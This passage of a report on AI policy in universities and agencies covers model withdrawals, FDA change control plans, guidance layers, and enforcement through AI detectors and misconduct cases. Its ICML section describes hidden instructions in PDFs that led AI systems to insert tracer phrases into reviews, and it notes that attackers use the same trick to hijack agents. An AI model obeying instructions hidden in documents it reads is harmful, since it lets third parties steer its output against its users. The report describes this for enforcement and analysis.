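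Fable also behaved a little differently after it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but stopped harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. A programming instructor who had tested Fable in its first week would not have seen this.

Few universities can have suffered much from this withdrawal, because the model had been public for only three days. Losing a model that courses had relied on for a year would be much worse. McIntosh suggests that a university should know which courses depend on a model, which assessments are designed around its abilities, what it would use instead, and how long switching would take. McIntosh's claim that most universities couldn't have answered those questions that Friday is plausible, but nobody measured it.

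A normal revision would have been useless here because a committee that met monthly might have removed Fable from its list just as the model came back. It is better for the rule to state the response in advance: "If a listed tool becomes unavailable, the head of IT may name a replacement for up to 60 days." The rule should also require any course that depends on a particular tool to offer another way to do the work. The order focused on nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to check passports, American students could have kept the model while their foreign classmates lost it.

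### When an approved tool changes

Software updates are a more common problem than withdrawals. A supplier can change what a tool does after an institution has approved it. Checking every update would take too much time, but without any checks the institution could no longer rely on its original approval.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this problem with medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission before making a significant change to a device. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead get a set of changes approved in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan." FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that each plan have three parts:

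- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

The manufacturer can then release any change that is in the plan and passes its tests. It will probably need a new application for a significant change that isn't in the plan, or for a planned change that fails its tests. All changes must stay within the device's intended use, as Healthcare Dive notes. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA can take legal action, including seizing devices. The FDA also recommends telling users that the device has a plan and what has changed.

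One plan covered Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers also compared its results for patient subgroups with the previous version's. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%) had such plans, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

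Poudyal, who ran the case test on Australian universities, argues in Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* that updates to AI tools need fresh approval. For example, a university might approve a tool to help lecturers write feedback, and an update might then let it propose grades too. The lecturer would still click "Confirm," but the software would already have suggested a score and given reasons for it. Poudyal says that feedback helps students learn, while grades often determine whether they progress, so approval for one shouldn't cover the other.

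Poudyal would require a review when a tool moves from feedback to grading, when its role in misconduct decisions changes, or when people step in only after it has produced a result. An academic with authority over assessment would decide, using evidence from technical and purchasing staff. An update that adds grading matters more at some universities than at others. The University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work if they review its output. The University of Sydney forbids AI-generated marks in assessments that count toward a grade, so the update would add a forbidden feature to a permitted tool.

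The two approaches fit together well. A move from feedback to grading changes the intended use, so it would fall outside an FDA-style plan anyway. The EU's AI Act also combines them. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, but exempts certain changes that the provider planned and documented in advance. A university could write its own short plan for the feedback tool:

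| Update | Response |
|---|---|
| A new layout or faster replies | Technical staff record it. |
| A new model doing the same job | Staff rerun the original test on a fixed set of essays. |
| The tool starts suggesting grades | Nobody uses that feature until the academic board approves it. |
| The supplier won't explain what changed | Staff treat it as a new model. |

The test should compare each version with the original standard as well as with the version before it. Otherwise, five updates that each lower agreement with human markers by two percentage points could all pass.

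A device manufacturer controls its own updates, but a university may learn of one only when a lecturer notices something odd. The university's contract should require notice of updates and, ideally, let it switch off new features. Good feedback is also harder to define than a correct diagnosis. Poudyal cites a 2024 comparison of feedback on 200 secondary school essays, in which humans did better than ChatGPT on four of five qualities, though the differences were fairly small overall. A single accuracy score could miss a decline in any one of these qualities.

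### Drafting and consulting

A committee can revise a rule quickly by changing one line and checking the new wording against its old test cases. After 12 such changes, however, the rule may contradict itself. The committee can make small changes during the year and redraft the full rule at its annual review.

Consultation is harder to shorten without losing something. A university could recruit a panel of students and staff at the start of the year, so that each consultation takes three weeks instead of a term. But its members will gradually become insiders and may stop noticing what confuses everyone else. An open comment page would let other people object.

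Some delays are outside the university's control. At the forum that Curnock Cook and Brennan describe, speakers singled out professional and regulatory bodies as an obstacle to change. Brennan works for Cadmus, an education company that helped run the forum and has a commercial interest in faster change. But the constraint is real, and when Coventry University moved its assessment entirely to coursework, it made exceptions where these bodies require something else. A university that wants to change the exams on an accredited nursing course should ask the professional body at the start, while drafting the rest of the rule.

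In an emergency, an institution can act first and consult afterward, though people will then be commenting on a decision already made. How quickly a change can fairly take effect depends on whether it loosens or tightens the rule. A university can permit a useful tool overnight with little unfairness to students, but if it creates a new offense, students need time to learn about it before the university punishes them for it.

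### A stable rule with guidance that can change

The approval step can take a day if the binding rule lets a named officer change the guidance beneath it. For example:

> Submitted work must give an honest picture of what the student can do. The deputy provost publishes guidance on what this means for current AI tools, and may change it. Departing from the guidance is not in itself misconduct, and no student will be penalized for following it. The academic senate receives every change and may reverse it.

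The deputy provost could then update the guidance the week a new product came out. Many universities already have a similar arrangement, since in Poudyal's test guidance settled most of the cases where the binding rules didn't address generative AI.

The FDA's rules for change control plans also have two layers. Congress gave the agency the power to approve such plans, and the agency describes in guidance what a good one contains. The 2024 edition of that guidance took its definition of AI from an executive order that President Trump revoked the next month. The agency published a new edition in August 2025 without needing a new law.

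But guidance isn't always quick. The FDA first discussed the idea publicly in April 2019, published draft guidance in April 2023, and finalized it in December 2024. Going from draft to final took 20 months, longer than Brown's whole committee process. An institution that consults on guidance as thoroughly as on a rule loses most of the time that guidance would save.

The guidance may also contradict the rule. If a binding policy forbids "text composed by software" and a new guidance page allows students to shorten paragraphs with AI, a student could follow the page and break the policy. The policy should take precedence in future cases, but the university shouldn't punish the student for its own mistake. Someone other than the author should check each change against the binding text. The university should also keep dated copies, so that a panel sitting in June can see the page as it was in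 March.

A panel may also start punishing people for ignoring advice. This is easy to do by accident, especially if the guidance often uses the word "must." The FDA states that "should" in its guidance means recommended but not required, and that manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. A university can adopt the same convention and require every misconduct charge to cite the binding provision that the student allegedly broke. Even then, a panel might treat any departure from the guidance as suspicious, which would make the advice nearly compulsory.

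The most serious danger is that an officer makes a decision that belongs to an elected or academic body. Suppose the city council has voted that an official in the housing office must read every letter refusing someone a home. A manager then issues guidance that reading one in ten is enough for routine refusals. The wording of the council's rule hasn't changed, but most applicants have lost the protection the council voted for.

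A binding rule can limit this by listing what the officer may not do, such as create an offense, remove a right or change what a course is meant to teach. It can also make any substantial change lapse after six months unless the council or senate confirms it. Sending every change to the senate protects less than it appears to, because members may stop reading the changes if there are 30 a year.

### What public agencies can speed up

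Public agencies have less freedom to shorten these steps because the law often prescribes them. In the United States, the main federal law is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In the EU, a law can authorize the European Commission to adjust parts of it through "delegated acts."

| Route | What it is for | What the agency can't skip |
|---|---|---|
| US notice and comment | Rules that bind the public | Publishing a proposal, considering comments and explaining the result |
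| US interim final rule | Urgent binding rules | A legally sufficient reason for acting before taking comments |
| US guidance | Explaining existing duties and how an agency plans to act | A binding rule, if it wants to create new duties |
| US internal instruction | Telling the agency's own staff how to work | Any separate duties, such as those in employment or records law |
| EU delegated act | Adding to or amending "non-essential" parts of a law | Time for the European Parliament and the Council to object |

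An agency using notice and comment can draft faster and assign more people to read the comments. But it must still address serious objections, because a court may strike down the rule if it doesn't. A final rule also normally can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication.

An agency can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and accept comments afterward if it has "good cause," meaning that the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts interpret this narrowly. The general speed of AI development probably wouldn't qualify, since an agency can anticipate new models, but a newly discovered flaw that exposed benefits records might. Universities can use provisional rules with fewer legal obstacles. Lander University in South Carolina labels its AI governance policy provisional, though it covers decisions as serious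 as admission and financial aid.

Guidance needs no comment period, but a court may set it aside if the agency treats it as binding. The fastest route is an instruction to the agency's own staff, because agency management and personnel matters are exempt from notice and comment. This exemption usually covers a rule on which documents employees may paste into a chatbot. So an agency can often change its own use of AI in days, even if it needs a year or more to change the duties of a company it regulates.

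Delegated acts are faster than new EU legislation but still take months. Under the AI Act, Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission can use delegated acts to change the compute threshold or add high-risk uses within areas the Act already lists, but not to ban a new practice or postpone the high-risk rules. Postponing those rules required legislation, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. In July 2026, it announced that the legislation was in force. Eight months is fast for a legislature, and the approaching August deadline surely helped.

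*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework that would let public bodies prepare some decisions in advance. It has six parts: monitoring what AI can do, sorting uses by risk, setting "if-then" controls, combining several safeguards, redesigning work around the tools, and reviewing everything on a fixed cycle. The framework is meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Xavier acknowledges that the article doesn't test it.

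The if-then controls could save the most time. Like review triggers, they reopen the rule, but they also change what people may do. For example, if a benefits office's AI system invents a reason for refusing a claim, the office could automatically require a second official to check every refusal until a review is complete. The office would have to plan for the extra work, or the checks could delay payments to everyone.

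Xavier suggests reviews every three or six months. The formula for review intervals gives a three-month cycle for the earlier example only if each review takes about 18 hours instead of 200. Eighteen hours is enough to look at incidents and software updates, but not to consult on a new rule.

### Telling people about the change

A revision doesn't help people who keep following the old version. If a person learns of each new version N months after its adoption, the average age of the evidence behind the rule that person follows is:

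**A + N + R/2**

With an adoption time A of two months and a revision interval R of one year, the average delay is eight months for someone who learns of the change at once and 12 months for someone who hears about it four months later. Each month's delay in telling people adds as much to this average as a month's delay in committee, and is usually much easier to avoid.

EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* (January 2026) suggests that institutional rules can fall far behind the way people use AI. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, and three partner organizations surveyed 1,960 people who work in higher education, about nine in ten of them in the United States. Of the respondents, 94% had used AI for work in the past six months, but 46% weren't aware of any policy or guidelines on using it, and 56% had done work with AI tools that their institution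 didn't provide.

EDUCAUSE concludes that many institutions have no policy, and doesn't think poor communication is the main explanation for the 46%. The people most likely to write or approve such policies were often unaware of any too, including 38% of executive leaders and 35% of technology professionals. EDUCAUSE's conclusion seems likely, but executives can also miss a policy that exists. The survey didn't check the answers against each institution's documents, so it can't show how many people missed an existing rule.

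The 56% is also easy to misread. McIntosh describes these tools as ones that institutions haven't "provided, evaluated or sanctioned," but respondents were asked only whether their institution provided them. Some may have been approved products that people paid for themselves. The respondents also weren't a random sample of university staff. Only 12% were faculty, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

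Still, the survey gives a committee little reason to assume that people will hear about a new rule or wait for one. Only 15 respondents said that uncertainty about policy had kept them from using AI. CUPA-HR's *AI Adoption and Attitudes in Higher Ed HR* analyzed the 349 respondents who worked in human resources and found that most of them were also unaware of any policy. This is a problem because other employees often ask human resources about workplace rules.

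A university should announce a rule change where people will need it. A student is more likely to see a rule about essays on the assignment page than in an email from the provost, and an employee is more likely to see a rule about confidential files on the screen where the approved chatbot opens. The notice should begin with what changed and when: "From March 1, you may use AI to shorten your own paragraphs." It can then link to the full policy.

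The university can then check whether its announcement worked by asking 50 randomly chosen people a question that the new rule answers differently from the old one. If half get it right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The estimate is too rough to compare two departments, but it is precise enough to show that the university should fix its announcement before revising the rule again.

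## Enforcing the rule and checking that it is followed

People can know a rule well and still break it. An institution needs evidence about a particular person to punish a breach, and a rough estimate of how many people break the rule to judge whether it works. Two large machine-learning conferences looked for such evidence in 2026. ICML hid random phrases in the papers it sent to reviewers, and NeurIPS ran submissions through an AI detector, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

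### Hidden phrases at ICML

*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes the two anonymous surveys behind ICML's two policies for reviewers. The first went to 1,100 people and offered a choice between limited AI use and a more permissive policy. Of the 150 who replied, several asked why a complete ban wasn't an option. The second survey included a ban as an option and went to 500 other reviewers, of whom 74 replied. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. About half would require the ban for reviews of their own papers.

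With 74 replies, the margin of error on the 40% is about 11 percentage points, and only about one in seven people answered. The surveys show that neither side was small, but they can't show which was larger.

Even the permissive policy, which let reviewers polish their writing with AI, didn't let them use it to judge a paper or write the review. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to review under the ban. Each submission also had to name one of its authors as a reviewer, so the organizers could reject a reviewer's own paper as a penalty, which most reviewers would care about.

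To check whether reviewers followed the ban, the organizers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, where a human reader wouldn't see it, that told any AI system to include both phrases in its review. There are about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer who wrote the right pair had almost certainly given the file to an AI system and used its output.

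Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, contained the phrases. They came from 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed to use no AI. The organizers deleted these reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, which belonged to 398 of the 506 reviewers. The other 108 weren't the designated reviewer for any active submission.

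The organizers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban at 0.0001. That comes to about one in 500 million per review. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

The count of 795 is a minimum. Reviewers can evade the method, and it was publicly known for almost the whole review period. AI models also don't always obey hidden instructions, though in the organizers' tests most models obeyed them more than 80% of the time. If the rate were exactly 80% and nobody evaded the method, the true number would be about 990. It is probably much higher, but the method can't measure how much higher.

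*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the same check flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban and 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 under the permissive policy. The organizers took no action on the reviews flagged under the permissive policy. Many reviewers had chosen their policy, and people who dislike AI would tend to choose the ban, so the difference doesn't show that the ban halved AI use. The 2.9% also suggests that the check catches only a small share of AI use, since about 70% of the reviewers surveyed said they were likely to use AI for polishing.

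Pangram, which sells an AI detector, estimated that 21% of the reviews at ICLR's 2026 conference were written entirely by AI. Pangram benefits from high estimates. ICLR also allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it, so the 21% doesn't measure rule-breaking at ICML. Still, the gap between ICML's 1% and Pangram's 21% is a good reason not to treat ICML's figure as the amount of AI use in reviewing.

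Some people lost papers without breaking any rule, because rejecting a reviewer's paper also penalized the coauthors. ICML could defend this better than most institutions, since the reviewers had explicitly accepted the ban and the evidence against them was extremely strong.

### A detector at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. In 2026 the track required papers to be "substantially written by human authors." Authors could use AI in their research, but in the text they could use it only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. They also had to state how they had used it.

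Hidden phrases only work on a document that the institution hands out, so they were no use for checking NeurIPS submissions. NeurIPS used Pangram's detector, which splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window where it puts the probability of AI text above 75%. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. A flagged window can contain human sentences, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that AI wrote every word of the paper.

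The number surprised the organizers, so they compared it with results for earlier papers. In the same track a year earlier, 8.2% of papers had scored 100%. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, reached 50%. The organizers also reran the detector with windows of about 100 words, so that one AI-written paragraph would not count against a whole page. The share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. A rule such as "no paper may score above 90%" is therefore incomplete without the window size.

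They based their decisions on the shorter windows:

| Score | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejected, normally with no appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or an author had another rejected paper | Rejected, normally with no appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or didn't say | Rejected, normally with no appeal | 22 |
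| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors could show that they had complied | 123 |

That makes 178 outright rejections. The figures aren't quite consistent, because 12.7% of the submissions is about 123 papers, and only 77 appear in the top row. Some of the others may be in the row below.

The rule in the 50% row had the useful side effect of rewarding honesty somewhat, because authors who admitted using AI faced a higher threshold than those who denied it. Honesty had no such reward in the courses where students told interviewers that they hid their AI use. The rule in the 80% row is harder to defend, since authors could lose the right to appeal for one paper because of a coauthor's other submission.

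Those who submitted the 123 borderline papers had until June 15 to send a version history. They had to identify a draft from before the AI edits and one from just after, and show that the AI had added nothing of substance. An honest author who wrote offline and saved over each draft couldn't do this, and the published policy hadn't asked anyone to keep drafts. The organizers expect such records to become standard. That would be fair if the call for papers required them before people started writing.

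The NeurIPS organizers tested the detector, Pangram, on papers from several conferences. The objection that nobody had validated it on academic machine-learning writing, which AI Productivity's *NeurIPS 2026 Used an AI Detector to Reject Papers* attributes to the researcher S. Berezin, is therefore wrong when put that strongly. The organizers also had a model edit or rewrite ten human-written passages in a dozen ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden rewriting but none of the permitted edits.

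Ten passages are very few, though. A test that makes no errors in n tries could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n. For the 159 old papers, that is about 2%. For ten passages, the exact limit is 26%. Scattered mistakes would rarely get a paper rejected, because most of its windows would have to fail. Mistakes caused by someone's writing style are more worrying, because the same style recurs in every window.

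Another complaint, according to PulseAugur's summary of a Reddit post, was that the track chairs' own papers scored between 24% and 69%. AI Productivity attributes the 69% to a rejected paper, so that figure is uncertain. If the chairs' papers did score that high, their scores count against the 50% threshold much more than against the 90% one.

Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote the sentences. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, gives a hypothetical example in which 40% of authors write mostly by themselves, 40% let AI do much of the thinking and the writing, and 20% do their own thinking but have AI write it up. A detector flags nearly everyone in the last two groups, so about two-thirds of the flagged papers come from people who let AI do much of the thinking.

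Whether to reject a flagged paper then depends on the cost of each mistake. Rejection is worthwhile if:

**P > W / (W + M)**

Here P is the probability that a flagged author handed over the thinking, W is the harm of wrongly rejecting an acceptable paper, and M is the harm of letting an unacceptable one through. If W is twice M, the threshold is two-thirds, which equals P in the example. If 25% of authors think for themselves but let AI write, and only 35% write by themselves, P drops to 62%, so the conference shouldn't reject a paper on the flag alone.

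Jessica admits that these shares are guesses, but still considers the flood of AI-generated papers a bigger threat than discouraging some good uses. Both groups of AI users had broken the NeurIPS rule, regardless of whether they or the AI did the thinking. The flag was therefore strong evidence of a breach but much weaker evidence of what the rule was meant to prevent.

ICLR was more cautious for its 2026 conference. It used detectors only to choose which papers its senior reviewers should check, and acted only if the reviewers found a concrete problem, such as invented references.

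### How many flags are wrong

A detector's error rate doesn't tell a disciplinary panel how likely a flagged student is to have broken the rule. That also depends on how common breaches are. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of honest work:

| Essays that break the rule | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong | Breaches missed |
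|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (1,000) | 800 | 90 | 10% | 200 |
| 5% (500) | 400 | 95 | 19% | 100 |
| 1% (100) | 80 | 99 | 55% | 20 |

The detector is identical in every row. In the last row most of the accused students are innocent, simply because there are so many honest essays for the detector to get wrong. With b for the share of essays that break the rule, s for the share of breaches caught and f for the share of honest work flagged, the general formula is:

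**share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + sb]**

A university rarely knows b. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, reported that 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 used some AI. Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, adds that 10% of "these submissions" contained more than 80% AI-written text. If that means 10% of the submissions that used AI, about 5% of all submissions were mostly AI-written. These figures don't measure rule-breaking, because they come from Turnitin's own system and many courses permit AI.

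A detector's flags are wrong much more often when a course permits some AI use. In the first row, 10% of essays break the rule. Suppose a fifth of the 9,000 honest students used AI to polish their prose, as their course allowed. If the detector flags half of these 1,800 essays, that adds 900 wrong flags. With 72 more from the other honest students, there are 972 wrong flags and 800 correct ones, so 55% are wrong again. ICML's organizers warned that allowing AI polishing would rule out certain detection tools.

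The risk to one student also adds up over a degree. If each honest essay has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a student who submits eight a year has a 7.7% chance of at least one wrong flag in a year and a 27% chance over four years. This assumes the errors are independent. If they depend on writing style, a few students will be wrongly flagged repeatedly and most will never be.

A much better detector would change the result. Jessica mentions that Pangram's own audits found that it wrongly flags about 1 in 10,000 human-written texts. At that rate, even if only 1% of essays broke the rule, about one flag in 80 would be wrong. A university would need to confirm that the rate holds for its own students' essays, including those by students writing in a second language.

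Other evidence helps too. In the 1% row, a flagged essay has a 45% chance of breaking the rule. Suppose the panel also finds an invented reference, and that such references appear in 20% of essays that break the rule but only 1% of essays that follow it. If the two signs are independent, the odds rise twentyfold and the probability rises to 94%. A second detector adds much less, because it is likely to misjudge the same essays.

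### Universities that accused the wrong students

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The university called these figures "substantially overstated." It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that it immediately dismissed any case based only on Turnitin's AI detector. But emails and documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC suggested that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025, more than a year after it learned of problems with it.

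The quarter that were dismissed would be about 1,500 of the disputed total of 6,000, and a dismissal doesn't prove that a student was innocent. But an accusation can harm a student even if the university later drops it. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared. Her transcript said "results withheld" in the meantime, and she believes this was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate job.

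Integrity officers had also asked students for notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. The ombudsperson at the University of Victoria in Canada calls asking students to prove their innocence "flipping the burden," according to The Martlet's *Report suggests students being treated unfairly in academic misconduct cases*. The ombudsperson also found decision-makers who started by believing the student had used AI, then looked for evidence of it.

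In England and Wales, students can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education. OIA's *Casework note* states that the university must prove the allegation on the balance of probability. The university should share all its evidence beforehand, including detector reports, and consider notes and drafts. It should also consider whether its suspicions reflect a disability or a second language. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) is one of four published case summaries:

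| Student | What happened | OIA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic student | The panel compared the essay with earlier work without sharing all of its evidence, and didn't properly consider the student's planning | OIA upheld the complaint, and the university later found no misconduct |
| International student | The university shared no evidence before an oral exam, which tested knowledge of the subject but not how the student had worked | OIA upheld the complaint |
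| International student | The student said they had looked up synonyms on Google, and the university treated this as admitting to AI paraphrasing | OIA partly upheld the complaint, but found a separate collusion finding reasonable |
| Student with a dissertation | The student told examiners that AI had helped write it, but hadn't declared this | OIA rejected the complaint |

In the synonyms case, the university hadn't considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, notes that a substantial body of research had already found this. Because the four summaries were chosen for their lessons, they can't show how often universities get such cases wrong, and the OIA says it receives few complaints about AI. The mistakes in these cases went well beyond the software. One student had an oral exam without having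 seen any of the evidence, which an accurate detector wouldn't have fixed.

The autistic student said the detector had also wrongly flagged an earlier essay. If that is true, it is consistent with errors falling repeatedly on the same people.

In January 2026, a New York judge examined a similar process and annulled a misconduct finding against an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber, 2026). Turnitin had scored the student's essay as 100% AI-generated. The student's parents ran two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0%, but the university didn't consider these results.

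The court found that an email the professor sent after the misconduct finding had undermined the accusation, that the student didn't get the adviser the university's own code promised, and that the official who issued the finding also decided the appeal. It didn't decide which detector was right. The only penalty had been a plagiarism workshop, which a university may see as too minor to need a full hearing, but the student also had a misconduct finding on record and was willing to sue over it.

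Other accusations have failed sooner. A student at the University of Houston-Downtown overturned an F on appeal (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*). A University of Melbourne student told the student union that a hearing officer had conceded in a five-minute meeting that the detection technology was unreliable (UMSU published the account). The university dropped the allegation a week later. It could have avoided the meeting by checking whether it had any other evidence before accusing the student.

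Many universities are giving up on AI detectors. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) describes the trend in the United States. Ansari found that 23 of 55 policy documents took a position on detection. Sixteen of these rejected detectors, five treated them as only an indicator, and one required them. These figures count documents, nine of which came from one university, so they don't show what share of universities have stopped using detectors.

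### The "enforcement illusion"

A rule against using AI stays in place when an institution stops using the detector that was supposed to enforce it. Many universities label assignments with traffic-light colours, where red typically means no AI, amber some AI and green free use. A student who uses AI at home for a "red" essay may risk very little.

In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) argue that such schemes communicate rules without changing how the assessment works. They call changes that rely on telling students what to do "discursive," a term Potkalitsky explains for schools in *Talk is cheap*. "Structural" changes alter the task itself, for example by adding a supervised discussion. The "enforcement illusion" is the belief that a rule protects an assessment when nobody can tell whether students follow it. The university keeps certifying that students can write unaided, while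 students who obey the rule may get lower marks than those who don't.

Australia's higher education regulator commissioned similar advice. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) write that detecting AI use with certainty is "all but impossible." They recommend that universities permit AI within set limits, design tasks where its use doesn't matter, or supervise students directly. They also warn that, in most cases, allowing any AI use effectively allows it for the whole task, which would make many amber labels pointless. Dawson and Liu helped write this advice too, so it isn't independent support for their earlier argument.

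One weakness in the argument is its standard of certainty, since a misconduct panel typically has to decide only what is more likely than not. It can act if a student leaves part of a chatbot's reply in an essay, cites books that don't exist, or can't explain the essay's argument. ICML also showed that near-certain proof is possible in special circumstances, though only against careless reviewers.

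Some people also obey rules that they could safely break. ICML asked reviewers who preferred the permissive policy what they would do under a ban, and concluded that disobedience would be "non-negligible, but not rampant." The organizers advised taking this "with a giant grain of salt," since the question was hypothetical and rule-breakers may be less likely to answer. But peer review has always depended on some trust. For example, few people would drop the rule that reviewers must keep papers confidential, even though nobody can really check whether they do.

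A rule that cannot be checked can still penalize people who break it and admit it. In the dissertation case, the student who told examiners about the AI received a mark of zero, while a classmate who did the same thing and said nothing might have passed. If most of a rule's penalties fall on people who confess, others will learn to keep quiet.

The charge of illusion is therefore strongest where a mark is supposed to certify what someone can do alone, and much weaker for practice work. For practice work, an instructor could replace "AI prohibited" with "Do this without AI, because the supervised exam in May will test the same skill." Nobody has to police this instruction, because students who ignore it risk doing worse on the exam.

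### Disclosure rules at 5,114 journals

Most research journals chose to require disclosure of AI use rather than ban it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), the largest study of the results, examined 5,114 leading journals and more than 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure.

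He and Bu used statistical patterns in the wording of abstracts to estimate how much AI-written text each group of journals published. The amount rose sharply from 2023 and grew at about the same rate in journals with and without policies. Three other detection methods gave similar results. The estimates cover large groups of papers, so they don't risk wrongly accusing an individual author, but they can't distinguish AI polishing from AI authorship.

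To measure disclosure, He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI writing help. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but the estimated proportion of AI content was then about 40 times that.

The true disclosure rate is probably higher, because the search covered only methods and acknowledgments sections, and some journals ask authors to disclose just before the references, in a cover letter, or in the submission system. Including those disclosures might double or triple the rate, but it would still be far below the estimated rate of use.

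About two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with AI policies, but about 70% of the journals had one. If journals with and without policies published similar numbers of papers, authors were no more likely to disclose where a policy required it.

The study can't show that the policies had no effect, because it doesn't include when each journal adopted its policy. For example, a journal that introduced a disclosure rule in December 2024 would be counted as having a policy throughout, so two years of papers that no policy covered would go into the policy group. If a rule cut AI writing by 20%, but half the papers in the group were older than their journal's rule, the measured difference would be only about 10%. Some papers published after a rule took effect were also written before it, because publication takes months.

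If researchers knew when each journal adopted its policy, they could compare the journal before and after that date with similar journals that hadn't adopted one yet. They would still have to consider that journals may have adopted policies because they were already receiving a lot of AI text. He and Bu acknowledge that the missing dates limit their conclusions, and that some policies may have been too new to show results.

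The study's title also implies a test that most of the policies weren't designed to pass. Nearly all the journals that required disclosure let authors use AI for writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect the policies to reduce AI text. The low number of disclosures is much better evidence of failure, because disclosure is what the rules required. Authors may not have known about the rule, may have thought light editing didn't count, or may have feared editors would think less of them. The data can't distinguish between these reasons, and each needs a different fix.

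### Rules that aged and rules nobody could check

People may ignore a rule on AI because it was unenforceable from the start, rather than because new models have overtaken it. One test is whether anyone could have proved a breach on the day the institution adopted the rule, using evidence it could realistically get.

| Rule or assumption | When adopted | Later | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
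| "This take-home exam needs no supervision, because AI can't pass it." | True | False, because AI improved | The exam |
| "AI may not write any of your sentences," checked with a detector from 2023 | Partly checkable | Unknown until someone tests the detector on current models | The check |
| "Do not ask AI for ideas." | Uncheckable from the finished essay | Still uncheckable | Make it advice, or supervise the work |
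| "Reviewers may use only AI tools that protect confidential papers." | ICML's organizers admitted they couldn't realistically enforce this | The same | Supply an approved tool, or openly rely on trust |
| "Every source you cite must exist." | Checkable | Still checkable | Nothing |

Faster revision helps with the exam and the detector, but not with the rule about ideas. A university could update that rule every semester with the newest product names and still never know whether anyone followed it. Treating this as a pacing problem would lead the committee to track model releases when it should be changing the assignment.

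People may still break a rule that is easy to check. Courts can easily find out whether a cited case exists, yet lawyers have kept filing invented ones despite the penalties. Because courts can check, they at least know about the problem.

Checks can also go out of date. ICML's method works only while AI models follow instructions hidden in a document. Developers have good reason to stop models from doing that, since attackers use the same trick to hijack AI agents. A future ICML could therefore find far fewer violations even if reviewers break the rule just as often.

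A drafter can record next to each rule what evidence would prove a breach, who can get that evidence and how often the check is wrong. If nobody can say what evidence would prove a breach, the committee should decide before the vote whether it is willing to rely on trust.

### Measurements that should reopen a rule

Misconduct cases are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret. It can fall because fewer people break the rule, because the detector has stopped working, or because instructors have given up reporting. An associate dean at the University of Victoria told The Martlet that there had been no integrity appeals for "months," which could be because decisions had improved or because students were too discouraged to appeal.

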